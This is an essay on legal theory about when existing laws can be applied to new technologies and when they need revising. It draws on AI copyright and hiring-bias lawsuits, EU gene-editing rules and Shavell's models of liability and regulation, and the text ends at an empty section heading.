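In 1916 a federal court in Montana had to decide whether officials could seize a car under a statute that let them confiscate wagons used to carry liquor into prohibited areas. If the aim was to punish people for bringing in liquor, it made sense to include cars, since a car could carry liquor just as a wagon could. But the court read the statute narrowly, as covering only the conveyances it named, and held that it did not apply to cars. Congress added automobiles the following year.

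Crootof and Ard call the features that matter "legally salient characteristics", and stress that these depend on the norm as well as the technology. Wagons and cars both have four wheels, which may matter under a statute about axles but doesn't help decide how fast a car may go. A good analogy for one norm can therefore be a bad one for another. Crootof and Ard add that newness is a poor guide to which features matter. The apparent novelty of ride-hailing apps distracted people from the fact that the apps sell car journeys, which the law already regulated.

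Lawyers also choose analogies to win cases. In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the US Supreme Court considered a company that rented out tiny antennas so customers could watch broadcast television over the internet. Aereo's lawyers compared the service to a home antenna with a video recorder, which was lawful. The majority compared it to cable television and ruled against the company. The dissenting justices compared it to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card, so any infringement would be the customers' doing. Each comparison fit part of the service and would have led to a different rule.

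Crootof and Ard distinguish three kinds of uncertainty a new technology can create: application uncertainty, about whether and how existing law covers it; normative uncertainty, about whether applying that law still achieves its aims; and institutional uncertainty, about who should decide. Analogy mainly addresses application uncertainty, which can be a gap or an overlap.

A gap arises when it is unclear whether any existing norm applies to a new technology. American federal gun law, for example, mostly regulates the sale and transfer of guns because few people had the skill or money to make one at home, but now anyone with a 3D printer can try. An overlap arises when several norms apply and may conflict. Different American regulators have treated Bitcoin as a currency, a security and a commodity, and each classification carries different duties.

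The same invention can look like an overlap between existing laws or a gap in them. Crootof and Ard borrow an example from another law professor, Kiel Brennan-Marquez, who asks his students to imagine that somebody invents the houseboat in a world with one set of laws for houses and another for boats. People who see an overlap will ask whether it is more like a house or a boat and apply the matching set of laws. People who see a gap will say that a floating home raises problems of its own and ask for a new law. Those who want a particular outcome have a reason to describe the houseboat in the way that favours it.

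### Analogies that mislead

A bad analogy can make a norm useless. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 applied the rules for surface warships to submarines, barring them from sinking a merchant ship until its passengers and crew were safe. A submarine has no room to take them aboard and cannot safely escort the ship to port, so commanders widely ignored the requirement in the Second World War. The rule still binds the states that accepted it, and according to Crootof and Ard, their lawyers now need awkward arguments to explain why their navies comply.

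Treating the internet as a place has caused subtler problems. American courts held spammers liable under an old tort against interfering with other people's belongings, but the same reasoning applied to useful programs that collect information from websites. Disability campaigners relied on the idea of the internet as a place to argue that websites were "places" of public accommodation under the Americans with Disabilities Act. This made many websites easier for disabled people to use, but it may have drawn attention away from the rest of the internet's infrastructure, where inaccessible designs became harder to change.

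Some AI researchers defend open publication with a doubtful analogy to software security, where engineers often publish the flaws they find because publication prompts somebody to fix them. Crootof and Ard, drawing on work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, observe that the analogy depends on how easily people can repair what publication exposes. Engineers can often patch a program within days, but if a published AI technique helps criminals and there is no comparable repair, openness may help the criminals more than their victims.

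Bad analogies can also become entrenched. Once courts have settled on one, people plan around it and may prefer a stable bad rule to renewed doubt. The technology then develops to suit the rule, which makes the analogy look more natural than it did at first. The danger is greatest early on, when nobody knows how people will use the technology. The makers of many household devices, for example, can now switch them off remotely. If this injures someone, a court might compare the maker to a repossession agent, a public utility or a landlord, and the first few decisions could determine what all such companies owe their customers. Crootof and Ard want judges to explain why they chose an analogy and to re-examine it when circumstances change. That is sound advice, although it would reduce the certainty that made applying existing norms attractive.

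### AI in the courts

In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California ruled days apart on whether a company may train AI on books without the authors' permission. Both applied the doctrine of fair use, under which American judges weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Easterbrook had complained in 1996 that courts applied this doctrine so unpredictably that trivial differences in the facts seemed to change the result.

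In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three writers sued the developer of the Claude models. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that Judge William Alsup assessed several of the company's acts separately. He ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use because it was transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose. Scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but downloading millions of books from pirate libraries to keep in a permanent collection was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over the Llama models, and Judge Vince Chhabria also found the training highly transformative. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), a page on a lawsuit-tracking site, he ruled for Meta on a record with no evidence of market harm.

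The judges disagreed about what counts as market harm. The writers in *Bartz* had warned of a flood of competing books. Alsup replied that this was like complaining about teaching schoolchildren to write because they might grow up to compete with established authors. Chhabria called this an "inapt analogy", because no schoolchild can produce countless books at almost no cost. He thought that such a flood could count as market harm even if none of the new books copied an old one, and that authors with better evidence might often win. Both judges applied the same statute but differed over which features of human learning mattered for the comparison.

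Neither ruling has settled the question. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers past copying of the listed books but leaves open claims about what the model produces. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* quotes a lawyer for the company as saying that Alsup's ruling on training "remains the law today." But a trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts, and the settlement means that no appeal will test it.

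The authors in *Kadrey* wanted to appeal at once, arguing that the question was novel and that judges had already diverged on it, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Meta denied that it was novel, Weld (2026) reported in *Meta Fights Authors' Bid For Quick Appeal In AI Training Case*. Crootof and Ard would expect both positions, since a litigant unhappy with the settled law gains by calling a question new. In July, Chhabria told the authors to wait until an appeals court could take the question together with other cases, according to Weld (2026) in *Authors Must Wait To Appeal Meta AI Order In 'Tidy Package'*. The authors are meanwhile pursuing a claim that Meta uploaded pirated books while sharing files.

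Discrimination law has needed less stretching. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through software made by Workday and was rejected every time. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that one rejection arrived at 1:30 a.m. on a weekend, and he began to suspect that no human had read his application. He sued in 2023, relying on an old duty. In 1971 the Supreme Court had held, in a case about an employer's intelligence tests and diploma requirement, that a selection method can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate.

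The harder question in *Mobley v. Workday* was whether a software company owes that duty, since the employers do the hiring. Judge Rita Lin ruled in July 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. She reasoned that an artificial distinction between human and software decision-makers could gut discrimination law. In June 2026 she allowed most of the remaining claims to proceed and held that California's discrimination law can apply to the use of Workday's software outside the state, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. Workday had objected that this made no sense for a Texan applying to a Texan employer. Lin has dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and kept those about discriminatory effects, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Workday denies all the claims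 and says that its customers make the hiring decisions. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024, following months of conversation with characters on the Character.AI app. Courts have generally treated goods as products but not the ideas in a book, and the app had features of both. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial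 or ruling on appeal.

In these four cases, applying existing norms has brought money to some of the people harmed and made companies answer questions in court. It has produced little settled law. Victims and companies often have good reasons to settle, but a settlement sets no precedent for later courts.

### Counting the gaps

Four lawsuits show little about how often existing law falls short. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez tried to count the failures, and summarised the results in Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?* He searched a sample of the academic literature in the sciences and social sciences for cases where AI had exposed, or would expose, a problem in American regulation. He completed the review in 2020 and found fifty such gaps, which he sorted into four classes using a framework by the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses.

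| Class | Share | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 42% | The technology is hard to classify, so it is unclear how the rule applies | Whether a weapon counts as autonomous |
| Targeting | 26% | The rule covers AI when it should not, or misses AI when it should cover it | Drunk-driving law in Colorado may catch a passenger whose car drives itself |
| Obsolescence | 20% | AI makes the rule irrelevant or unenforceable | California's insurance discount for safe drivers, when software does the driving |
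| Novelty | 12% | The behaviour needs tailor-made government action | Certifying a medical algorithm that keeps learning after approval |

Gutierrez took the results as reassurance that AI requires few, if any, overhauls of government. The largest class of gaps supports this view, because courts and regulators can often settle how to classify something without new legislation. But the other three classes contain 29 of the fifty gaps (58 percent), and closing most of those would probably require changing a rule. When Gutierrez writes that officials can "adapt" existing regulation, he includes amending it. His figures therefore support modest revision at least as much as applying existing rules unchanged.

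The count is also a limited measure of risk, because it reflects what scholars chose to write about and gives a misdirected insurance discount the same weight as an unsafe medical device. Gutierrez finished two years before the release of ChatGPT, and he himself warned that future applications of AI might lead to different findings.

### How far an agency can stretch an old statute

Government agencies, like courts, can apply old statutes to new technologies, and they don't have to wait for a victim to sue. Two recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for agencies in the United States to do this.

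*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned limits on carbon dioxide from power stations, which the Environmental Protection Agency had set under a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act. The limits assumed that electricity companies would move production from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The US Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it settles a question of such economic and political importance, and that vague words in an old statute were not enough. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that Congress writes broad statutes so that agencies can deal with new and big problems.

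*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended a forty-year practice in which judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute as long as it was reasonable. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has kept to it since. An agency that reinterprets a decades-old statute because of AI can seldom meet either condition. At oral argument, Justice Kagan asked whether Congress would really want judges to settle the policy questions that a future AI statute left open.

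An agency that enforces a ban on deceptive business practices can still act against a company that lies about what its chatbot does, since lying to customers is the core case of deception. If the same agency interpreted the ban as giving it power to license the training of every large AI model, it would probably lose in court. The two decisions leave agencies free to apply old norms to familiar wrongs and discourage them from using those norms to create a new system of control. People who favour applying existing norms because legislators authorised them should have little objection to this. But the larger changes are left to Congress, which may take years to act.

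Even for familiar wrongs, applying a norm depends on officials' willingness to enforce it. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination claims based on effects rather than intent. The statutes did not change, but more of the enforcement now falls to private plaintiffs such as Mobley.

### Which harms application handles well

Applying existing norms works best when AI causes a familiar harm, the victims can prove it, and a court can reach someone able to pay. Fraud, invented court citations, pirated books, biased selection of job applicants and some badly designed consumer products fit this description. The most traditional claim in *Bartz*, that Anthropic had taken books from pirate libraries, cost the company $1.5 billion. Judges had much more trouble with training, where an enormous number of new books could cause harm even if none of them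 infringed anyone's rights. Existing norms are also a poor answer to harms so large that no company could pay for them, since a lawsuit usually comes after the damage.

A norm can also apply to a new technology even when the usual way of checking compliance doesn't work. Wang and Barocas explain that a conventional screening program has one task, so an auditor can run it on past cases with known outcomes and measure its errors. A general-purpose model has no single task, and its answers can shift with the wording of the request or with later adjustments to the model. An employer that asks such a model to rank applicants has the same duty not to discriminate as one that buys conventional screening software, but it will find compliance much harder to demonstrate, and drawing an analogy with older software won't provide the missing test.

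## How can one tell that a norm needs revising?

Crootof and Ard use the example of a self-driving car on a motorway with a speed limit to separate questions that people often confuse. One is whether a limit written for human drivers covers the car at all. If it does, another is whether holding the car to it does any good. For example, a limit that allows for slow human reactions may be pointless for a machine that reacts faster, while a limit that saves fuel is as useful as before. People may also have changed their minds about what speed limits are for. The last question is who should decide. A court can extend the old limit but has no general power to make new law. A legislature can write new rules but knows less about the subject than an agency does, and an agency that understands road safety may know little about robots.

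Put in order, these questions form a test of whether a norm needs revising.

| Step | Question | What to do if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Does the norm settle what to do in the new case? | Interpret it |
| Fit | Does the result serve the norm's purpose? | Change the norm, unless the mismatch is small enough to tolerate |
| Purpose | Is that purpose still the right one? | Choose a new purpose and write a norm to suit it |
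| Authority | Does the body that would apply the norm have the power and the knowledge to do so? | Give it both, or give the task to another body |

Interpretation alone is enough only when the problem arises at the first step. The order of the steps matters because a legislature that starts by debating purposes may replace a norm that already gave the right result.

### Does the norm give an answer?

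Gutierrez sorted the gaps in American regulation into four classes, which go back to Bennett Moses's *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007). Only one of them, uncertainty, belongs to the first step, and there is often less of it than people think. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes mocked a Vermont justice of the peace who said he could not decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law of churns.

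Technology sometimes makes it truly unclear how a rule applies. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who bore a child was also its genetic parent. Now one woman can supply the egg and another can carry the child, so a rule that gives custody to "the mother" could mean either woman. In *Davis v. Davis*, a divorcing couple in Tennessee disputed who should have their frozen embryos. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave them to the wife. An appeal court gave the couple joint control. The state's supreme court then held that embryos were neither persons nor property, and decided the case by weighing the two parties' interests. The courts disagreed about how to treat the embryos, but they settled the dispute without a new statute.

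Such uncertainty can arise even when drafters are careful. Bennett Moses distinguishes two meanings of "open texture", a term Hart took from Waismann. Lawmakers can reduce Hart's kind of vagueness by drafting more carefully, for instance by listing what counts as a vehicle. Drafting cannot eliminate Waismann's kind, because the world can always change in a way that makes it unclear whether the words apply.

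In most legal systems people may do whatever the law does not forbid, so a new activity that no norm covers is allowed. Those who want a special law for a new technology usually object to this default, and their complaint belongs under fit or purpose.

### Does the answer serve the purpose?

The laws of war forbid attacks on civilian "objects". A group of experts on the law of cyber warfare considered whether an army that destroys civilian data has made such an attack. They reasoned that an object must be visible or tangible, and that data is neither. On their reading, an army may not blow up a local bank branch but may erase the records of everybody's accounts. Crootof and Ard call conclusions of this kind defensible but problematic. The norm gives an answer, but it is underinclusive because it leaves out a case that its purpose covers.

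Norms become underinclusive in several ways. Some are tied to a technology that people stop using. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was supposed to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which then meant copying onto tape. It left out recordings on computer hard drives, and music players that copied from those drives made it ineffective in less than six years. Other norms apply to too narrow a group. American law restricts what "financial institutions" may do with customers' information, but companies that gather similar information from web browsing fall outside the definition. Changing habits can also leave a norm underinclusive. A 1986 statute let American investigators obtain emails more than 180 days old from a server without a warrant. This made some sense when people downloaded their mail and deleted the server's copy, but once storage became cheap, they left years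 of emails on the server.

An overinclusive norm applies to cases outside its purpose. American truck drivers must stop for at least ten hours a day to rest, but a self-driving truck would not need the stop. Congress designed the complicated rules and heavy penalties of the 1976 copyright law for companies and deliberate pirates, but home computers and video recorders then brought ordinary households under them. Crootof and Ard warn that such a norm wastes money, lets officials choose whom to pursue because they cannot sensibly enforce it against everyone, and leads people who think it unfair to stop obeying it.

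Hardly any norm fits its purpose exactly, so a mismatch alone cannot justify revision. Bennett Moses imagines a "bubble car" that makes no noise or pollution and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, and a noisy "hover car" that flies above the park. A ban on vehicles in the park would keep out the harmless bubble car but might not cover the noisy hover car. Lawmakers often accept some misfit in return for a short rule that is easy to apply, or because they had to compromise. An unforeseen technology upsets that balance. The useful question is therefore whether the norm now fits worse than its makers were willing to accept.

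In the 1840s, for example, American judges held that railway workers assumed the risks of their job and could not sue their employer for certain injuries, partly because the workers seemed best placed to prevent accidents. Once power brakes and automatic couplers were available, the companies were better placed, since only they could install them. But they had little reason to do so while workers bore the cost of accidents, and only about 16,000 of the nearly 95,000 new freight cars in 1890 had train brakes. In 1893 Congress required the equipment and stopped companies that lacked it from arguing that their workers had assumed the risk.

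According to *Does Technology Require New Law?* (Friedman, 2001), technology affects law mainly by altering the facts that justify a rule, making a rule easier to break or harder to enforce, or leaving a legal category without meaning. The legislature does not always have to act in response. When businesses began to keep their accounts on computers, the American rule that admitted only original business records as evidence would have excluded printouts, so many courts changed the rule themselves.

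A rule can also lose its justification entirely. A California statute of 1872 treated a husband as the father of his wife's child, whatever the evidence, if the couple lived together and he was not impotent. This avoided speculation when nobody could establish paternity. Courts were using blood tests by the 1930s, but California did not let them override the presumption until 1980. Bennett Moses adds that there may still be good reasons to stop a husband from disowning a child because of a DNA test. But anyone who gives those reasons is proposing a new purpose for the rule, which is a matter for the next step.

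### Is the purpose still the right one?

Crootof and Ard describe how the aims of law change. Before industrialisation, an injured American mostly had to prove that the defendant had caused the injury. Factories and railways then injured so many people that judges began to require proof of carelessness as well, possibly to protect young industries. In the 1960s, when mass-produced goods were widespread, courts moved back towards compensating victims. Each change looks like an improvement to anyone who accepts its aim.

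In *The technology triad*, Hopster and Maas (2023) doubt that there is a fixed standard for deciding which aim is right. They call a problem first-order if people can deal with it under their existing norms and values. A second-order disruption puts those norms and values in doubt. Ethicists had studied how technology and morality shape each other, and lawyers how technology and law do. Hopster and Maas combine the two, so that in their account a new law can change people's values and a change in values can change the law.

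Hopster and Maas use privacy as their historical case. Online markets, where companies profit from information about their users, had put privacy under pressure. In 2010 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, said that people had become comfortable sharing more about themselves and that the social norm had evolved. If he was right, the old privacy laws were protecting something that people no longer much wanted. The European Union instead chose to protect privacy, and adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016. Hopster and Maas argue that the regulation channelled and redirected the way the value of privacy was evolving.

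The GDPR's contents help explain how a law could do this. An older idea of privacy concerned secrets and being left alone. The GDPR gives people rights over information that may not be secret, such as the right to see what a company holds about them and, in some circumstances, to have it erased. A European who now complains that an app will not delete her account is relying on an idea of privacy that the law helped spread. If someone had asked in 2010 whether privacy law still had the right purpose, the answer would have depended on whether they used the values of 1995, those that Zuckerberg described, or those that the GDPR would later encourage.

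Lane (2025), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, suspects a deeper difficulty. Drawing on Wittgenstein, he argues that people can inquire together only if they already agree in many of their judgements, and that a disruptive technology can break this agreement. He is responding to the common view that such a technology prompts people to inquire by making them uncertain. He compares the refrigerator with the mechanical ventilator. A family that owned a refrigerator plainly no longer needed daily deliveries of ice. The ventilator, however, let doctors keep patients alive in circumstances that nobody had met before, and it was unclear what their duty of care required. If people no longer agree in enough of their judgements, the debate about purpose might get nowhere for years.

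That would seriously limit the test, but it does not make all purposes equally good. Lane himself insists that the change in medical and moral attitudes to homosexuality in the late twentieth century was progress. People can state which purpose they are using and where it came from, so that others can dispute it.

### Who should decide?

In the 1880s the US Congress wanted to control railway freight rates, but it lacked the economic expertise to set them itself and could not monitor the companies. It considered letting customers sue over unfair rates, but doubted that ordinary judges would be competent or quick enough. So in 1887 it created the Interstate Commerce Commission. One could accept the goal of fair rates and still see that no existing institution could pursue it well.

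The opposite problem is having too many institutions. A modern John Deere tractor contains so much software that about ten American agencies may have some claim to regulate it. Each may be competent in its own field while none is in charge, and reinterpreting the word "tractor" in existing rules won't fix that.

A norm can fail the test without anybody revising it. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (Liu, Maas and colleagues, 2020) calls the adjustment of rules within the existing legal system "development" and describes two other outcomes. In "displacement", technical means take over work that legal rules used to do. In "destruction", part of the legal framework declines, for example because political deadlock leaves a known problem unaddressed. All three can happen at once. Drones, for instance, may lead to new rules on no-fly zones while the police use drones for surveillance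 and gangs use them to smuggle drugs.

Liu and colleagues also explain why testing a norm once may not be enough. A device can disrupt the law when it is invented, when somebody notices a further use for it, and when people take up that use, perhaps years later. A norm that passes the test when a technology is new may therefore fail after people find further uses for the technology.

### Gene-edited crops in the European Union

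European law on gene-edited crops has been through all four steps. A 2001 directive requires a risk assessment and official consent before anyone releases a genetically modified organism (GMO) into the environment. It defines a GMO as an organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally by mating or natural recombination. But the directive exempts organisms produced by mutagenesis. For decades breeders had used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations in seeds and kept the plants that turned out well. Scientists have since learned to change a genome at a chosen place, as the Council of the EU (2026) records in the opening recital of the new law.

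Gene editing without foreign DNA is also a kind of mutagenesis, and the GMO directive's exemption for mutagenesis did not distinguish old methods from new. The Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and several other groups argued that the exemption should not cover the new methods. The Advocate General, an adviser to the Court of Justice, thought that it could. In July 2018, in case C-528/16, the Court disagreed with him. It resolved the ambiguity by interpreting the exemption in light of a recital under which the directive should not apply to techniques with a long record of safe use, and concluded that only those techniques were exempt. Gene-edited crops were therefore subject to the full GMO rules.

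The Court thought its answer fit the directive's purpose, which was to protect health and the environment with precaution, because the new methods might carry risks similar to those of inserting foreign genes. Many plant scientists thought the ruling covered too much. If two plants carry the same mutation, one from irradiated seed and the other from gene editing, only the edited plant needs approval. Laboratory tests may be unable to tell them apart, which also makes the rule hard to enforce. Supporters of the ruling could reply that editing lets breeders make more changes, faster, than random mutation does, and that there was little experience with it. That is a fair argument for caution about gene editing in general, but a weaker one for treating two identical plants differently. In April 2021 a European Commission study found strong indications that the GMO rules were not fit for purpose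 for some of the new techniques.

The aims of regulating edited plants had meanwhile grown. The European Commission describes the new rules as supporting innovation and sustainability while keeping high standards of protection. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* quotes a blunter statement: "we have chosen innovation, competitiveness, and food security." Other values favoured restriction. Edited plants are banned from organic farming, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026), even though some of them could have come from conventional breeding. Organic farmers and their customers care partly about how a plant was made.

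The Court had the authority to interpret "mutagenesis" in the directive, but not to create a new procedure for low-risk plants or write rules about patents. Those tasks required legislation from the European Parliament and the Council, which normally begins with a proposal from the Commission. The Court also considered only the questions that a French court had sent it.

The Commission made its proposal on 5 July 2023, almost five years after the judgment. Negotiators reached a provisional deal in December 2025, and Parliament approved it on 17 June 2026 (Brunton, 2026, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*). The regulation creates two categories. According to the patent attorneys J A Kemp (2026), the first covers plants that meet criteria meant to identify genetic changes that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. These plants will be exempt from most of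 the GMO rules, while other edited plants will stay closer to the old regime. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) describes the change as a shift in focus from how a plant was made to its final genetic make-up. The definition of what is regulated has changed, so different duties will apply to the same plant.

The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but all except a few of its articles apply only from 17 July 2028, almost ten years after the judgment. In September 2026 the Commission was still collecting evidence for the detailed rules the system needs. Until 2028, a company that wants to grow an edited potato in Europe must mostly follow the 2001 directive as the Court interpreted it. Even after that, the old rules will still cover edited animals and microorganisms, and plants that carry genes from species they could not breed with.

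The United States had answered a similar question in 1986, when the White House published a framework under which existing agencies would govern biotechnology mainly through existing statutes. The White House reasoned that the risk lay in a product's characteristics and that the method of making it was not dangerous in itself. The framework assigned food to the Food and Drug Administration, pesticides to the Environmental Protection Agency, and plants that might be pests to the Department of Agriculture.

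This was quicker, and by 2019 Americans could buy oil from gene-edited soybeans. But it left a gap, because the Department of Agriculture's powers rested on laws about plant pests. Those powers covered most early engineered crops because developers had used DNA from a pest, often a bacterium that carries genes into plants. In 2011 the department decided that a lawn grass engineered to survive weedkiller was outside its rules because its makers had used no pest. That decision was correct if the purpose of the rules is to keep out pests, but the rules are badly underinclusive if the purpose is to examine engineered plants before release. The department rewrote its regulations in 2020, and a federal court struck down the new version in December 2024. Products reached the market under the American choice of 1986 for nearly forty years, but that choice only postponed the question of revision.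 The EU's new first category rests on much the same idea about products that the White House adopted in 1986.

### When "outdated" means "unwelcome"

People who want a different policy have a reason to call the present law outdated, because that sounds like an observation rather than a demand. Bennett Moses complained in an earlier article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, that people who say the law cannot keep up seldom say what keeping up would mean. Crootof and Ard similarly argue that people can present a judgement about what the law should be, deliberately or not, as a neutral-sounding claim about how it applies.

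Under this test, anyone who calls a norm outdated has to say how it fails. Suppose a ride-hailing company calls employment law outdated. It may mean that it is unclear whether its drivers are employees, which a court can decide. It may mean that treating them as employees would hurt the people the law protects, in which case it should provide evidence about drivers' pay and hours. Or it may think that flexible work should matter more than job security. That is a legitimate view, but new technology doesn't prove it right, so the company has to win the political argument for it.

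The debate over crops mixed these claims in the same way. A legislator who cared only about health and the environment could accept the complaint about identical plants, which concerns fit, but reject the wish to compete with American seed companies, which concerns purpose. People who like the law as it stands can also disguise a claim about purpose. Someone who opposes all genetic engineering could defend the 2018 judgment as simply what the directive meant, without arguing that the benefits of its strictness outweighed the drawbacks.

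An advocate can still evade the test by redescribing the purpose. Wheat that needs less fungicide is good for the environment, so a reform that its backers want for commercial reasons can be presented as a better way of serving the old aim. One check is to read the aims that lawmakers wrote down before the technology arrived. Article 1 of the 2001 directive mentions precaution, protecting human health and the environment, and bringing national laws closer together, but not competitiveness, so anyone who relies on competitiveness has to defend it as a new aim.

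## Why does revision tend to dominate when the risks are still ahead?

Testing whether an old norm fits a new technology requires a case, and courts need one too because they decide disputes about acts, harms and claimants. Suppose that a company plans to let an AI system run a region's electricity grid, and some engineers fear it could one day black out the region for weeks. A resident who sued the company for negligence today would lose, because nobody has lost power yet and she has no damage to show. A legislature, however, can act on the engineers' forecast alone and revise the law by giving the company a new duty to keep human operators in the control room.

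Courts can sometimes stop a harm before it happens, but they usually require it to be probable and imminent. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might destroy the Earth. An American appeals court held in 2010 that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle anyone to sue, so the judges did not have to decide whether the fear was well founded.

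Anticipatory governance, or acting on risks before they materialise, therefore consists mostly of writing new duties. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) collects the arguments of legal scholars who want to regulate AI this way. Two of them, Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski, argue that regulating in advance lets society decide collectively how to design AI systems and may prevent harms, whereas lawsuits mostly compensate for harms that have already happened.

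### Norms that assume few people can do harm

Existing norms often leave a dangerous act uncontrolled because hardly anyone could perform it when legislators wrote the rules. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental lawyer Edward Parson describes how governments control risky biological experiments. Public agencies fund much of the research, so they can review proposals, attach conditions and impose a moratorium, and private laboratories tend to follow their lead. This works as long as experimenters need a laboratory and a grant. But when Parson wrote, companies were starting to sell gene-editing kits for about $200, and enthusiasts expected thousands of hobbyists to design microbes at home.

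The kits could not do much at that stage, but they illustrate the problem. A condition on research grants cannot bind hobbyists working at home who never applied for a grant, and no court could interpret it broadly enough to cover them. Somebody would have to write a new duty, perhaps for the companies that sell the kits.

### When acting early is worth the cost

A gap in the law is not always worth filling early. Some invented figures for the electricity grid help explain why. Suppose that a rule requiring human operators costs £20 million, counting wages, delayed savings, and the price of any mistakes in a rule that lawmakers drafted without experience. If they wait, they will write a rule after the first disaster anyway. Acting early therefore gains only what it prevents of that first disaster. If the operators would prevent half of the expected damage, the rule saves

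probability of a first disaster × loss × ½

If the probability of disaster is 5 percent and the loss would be £1,000 million, the rule saves £25 million and is worth its cost. At 3 percent it saves £15 million, which is less than it costs. The break-even probability is 4 percent. If the disaster would cost only £100 million, the rule saves £2.5 million even at 5 percent, and the legislature should wait.

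Two engineers who put the probability at 3 and 5 percent nearly agree, yet the first should oppose the rule and the second should support it. If the event has never happened, no record of past accidents can settle which estimate is right. The exact probability can matter less when the potential loss is large. If the blackout would cost £10,000 million, the rule is worth its cost at any probability above 0.4 percent. This is why people who favour early rules often stress the worst case, but the same reasoning could justify almost any rule if nobody questions how large the worst case is.

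### When the company cannot pay

The rule would be unnecessary if the fear of lawsuits already persuaded the company to keep its operators. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that help decide between liability and regulation: whether the authorities or the companies know more about the risk, whether the companies could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each method costs to administer.

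*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with assets of $30,000, who treats liability of $100,000 exactly like liability of $30,000 because they have no more than that to lose. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and might then spend too little on the plant's safety.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expressed this mathematically. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident would cause. Society wants the company to choose the x that minimises

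x + p(x)h

But if the company has assets of y, and victims sue with probability q, it will instead minimise

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is whichever is smaller, the harm or the company's assets. Unless victims are certain to sue and the company can pay in full, it takes too little care.

The operators in the grid example cost £20 million and reduce the probability of a blackout from 5 to 2.5 percent. Suppose the company must pay for any blackout it causes, careless or not. If it has only £100 million, the operators save it an expected £2.5 million, so it will not hire them. Hiring them is worthwhile for the company only if its assets exceed £800 million. If victims sue only half the time, even a company that could pay the whole £1,000 million would expect to save just £12.5 million, and would not hire the operators.

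Liability for negligence works better because a careful company escapes liability completely, instead of just being less likely to incur it. If a court would count hiring the operators as sufficient care, assets of £400 million would be enough to make the company hire them. Shavell also found that insolvency is a smaller problem under negligence. But the company has to know what a court will count as sufficient care, and that is hard to guess for a machine that has never failed.

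Insurance doesn't reliably solve the problem either. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims, so it can be rational not to buy it. A legislature could make insurance compulsory, but that is another new duty, and if insurers can't observe how careful a company is, being insured may weaken its reasons to take care.

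In Shavell's model, it is often best to combine regulation with liability. The regulator cannot tell how much harm each company might do, so if it relied on regulation alone, it would set one standard suited to the average. Safer companies would then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. If companies can also be sued, the regulator can set a lower minimum, and companies that could do more harm will exceed it because they fear lawsuits. Liability adds nothing only when lawsuits are so unlikely, or assets so small, that no company would do more than the minimum. His argument therefore supports adding duties to existing liability law, but rarely replacing it.

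*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reaches a similar view of AI. It argues that ordinary liability is reasonably well suited to harms from products such as consumer robots and self-driving vehicles, but has acute weaknesses as a way to govern the development of the most advanced models. Under proposals such as California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, developers could have been liable for negligence when customers misused a model to harm other people. Judges and juries would then have had to decide how careful a developer should be.

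On the other side, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that AI scholars have concentrated on prevention and neglected what should happen after an accident. Even a sophisticated list of risks cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only when people use a system, which is a strong reason to keep liability in place alongside any early rules. Yet the reforms the paper surveys include presuming that an AI system was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. That would change the rules of proof, so even people who prefer to act after harm occurs may need to revise the law in advance.

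### Irreversible harm and entrenched technology

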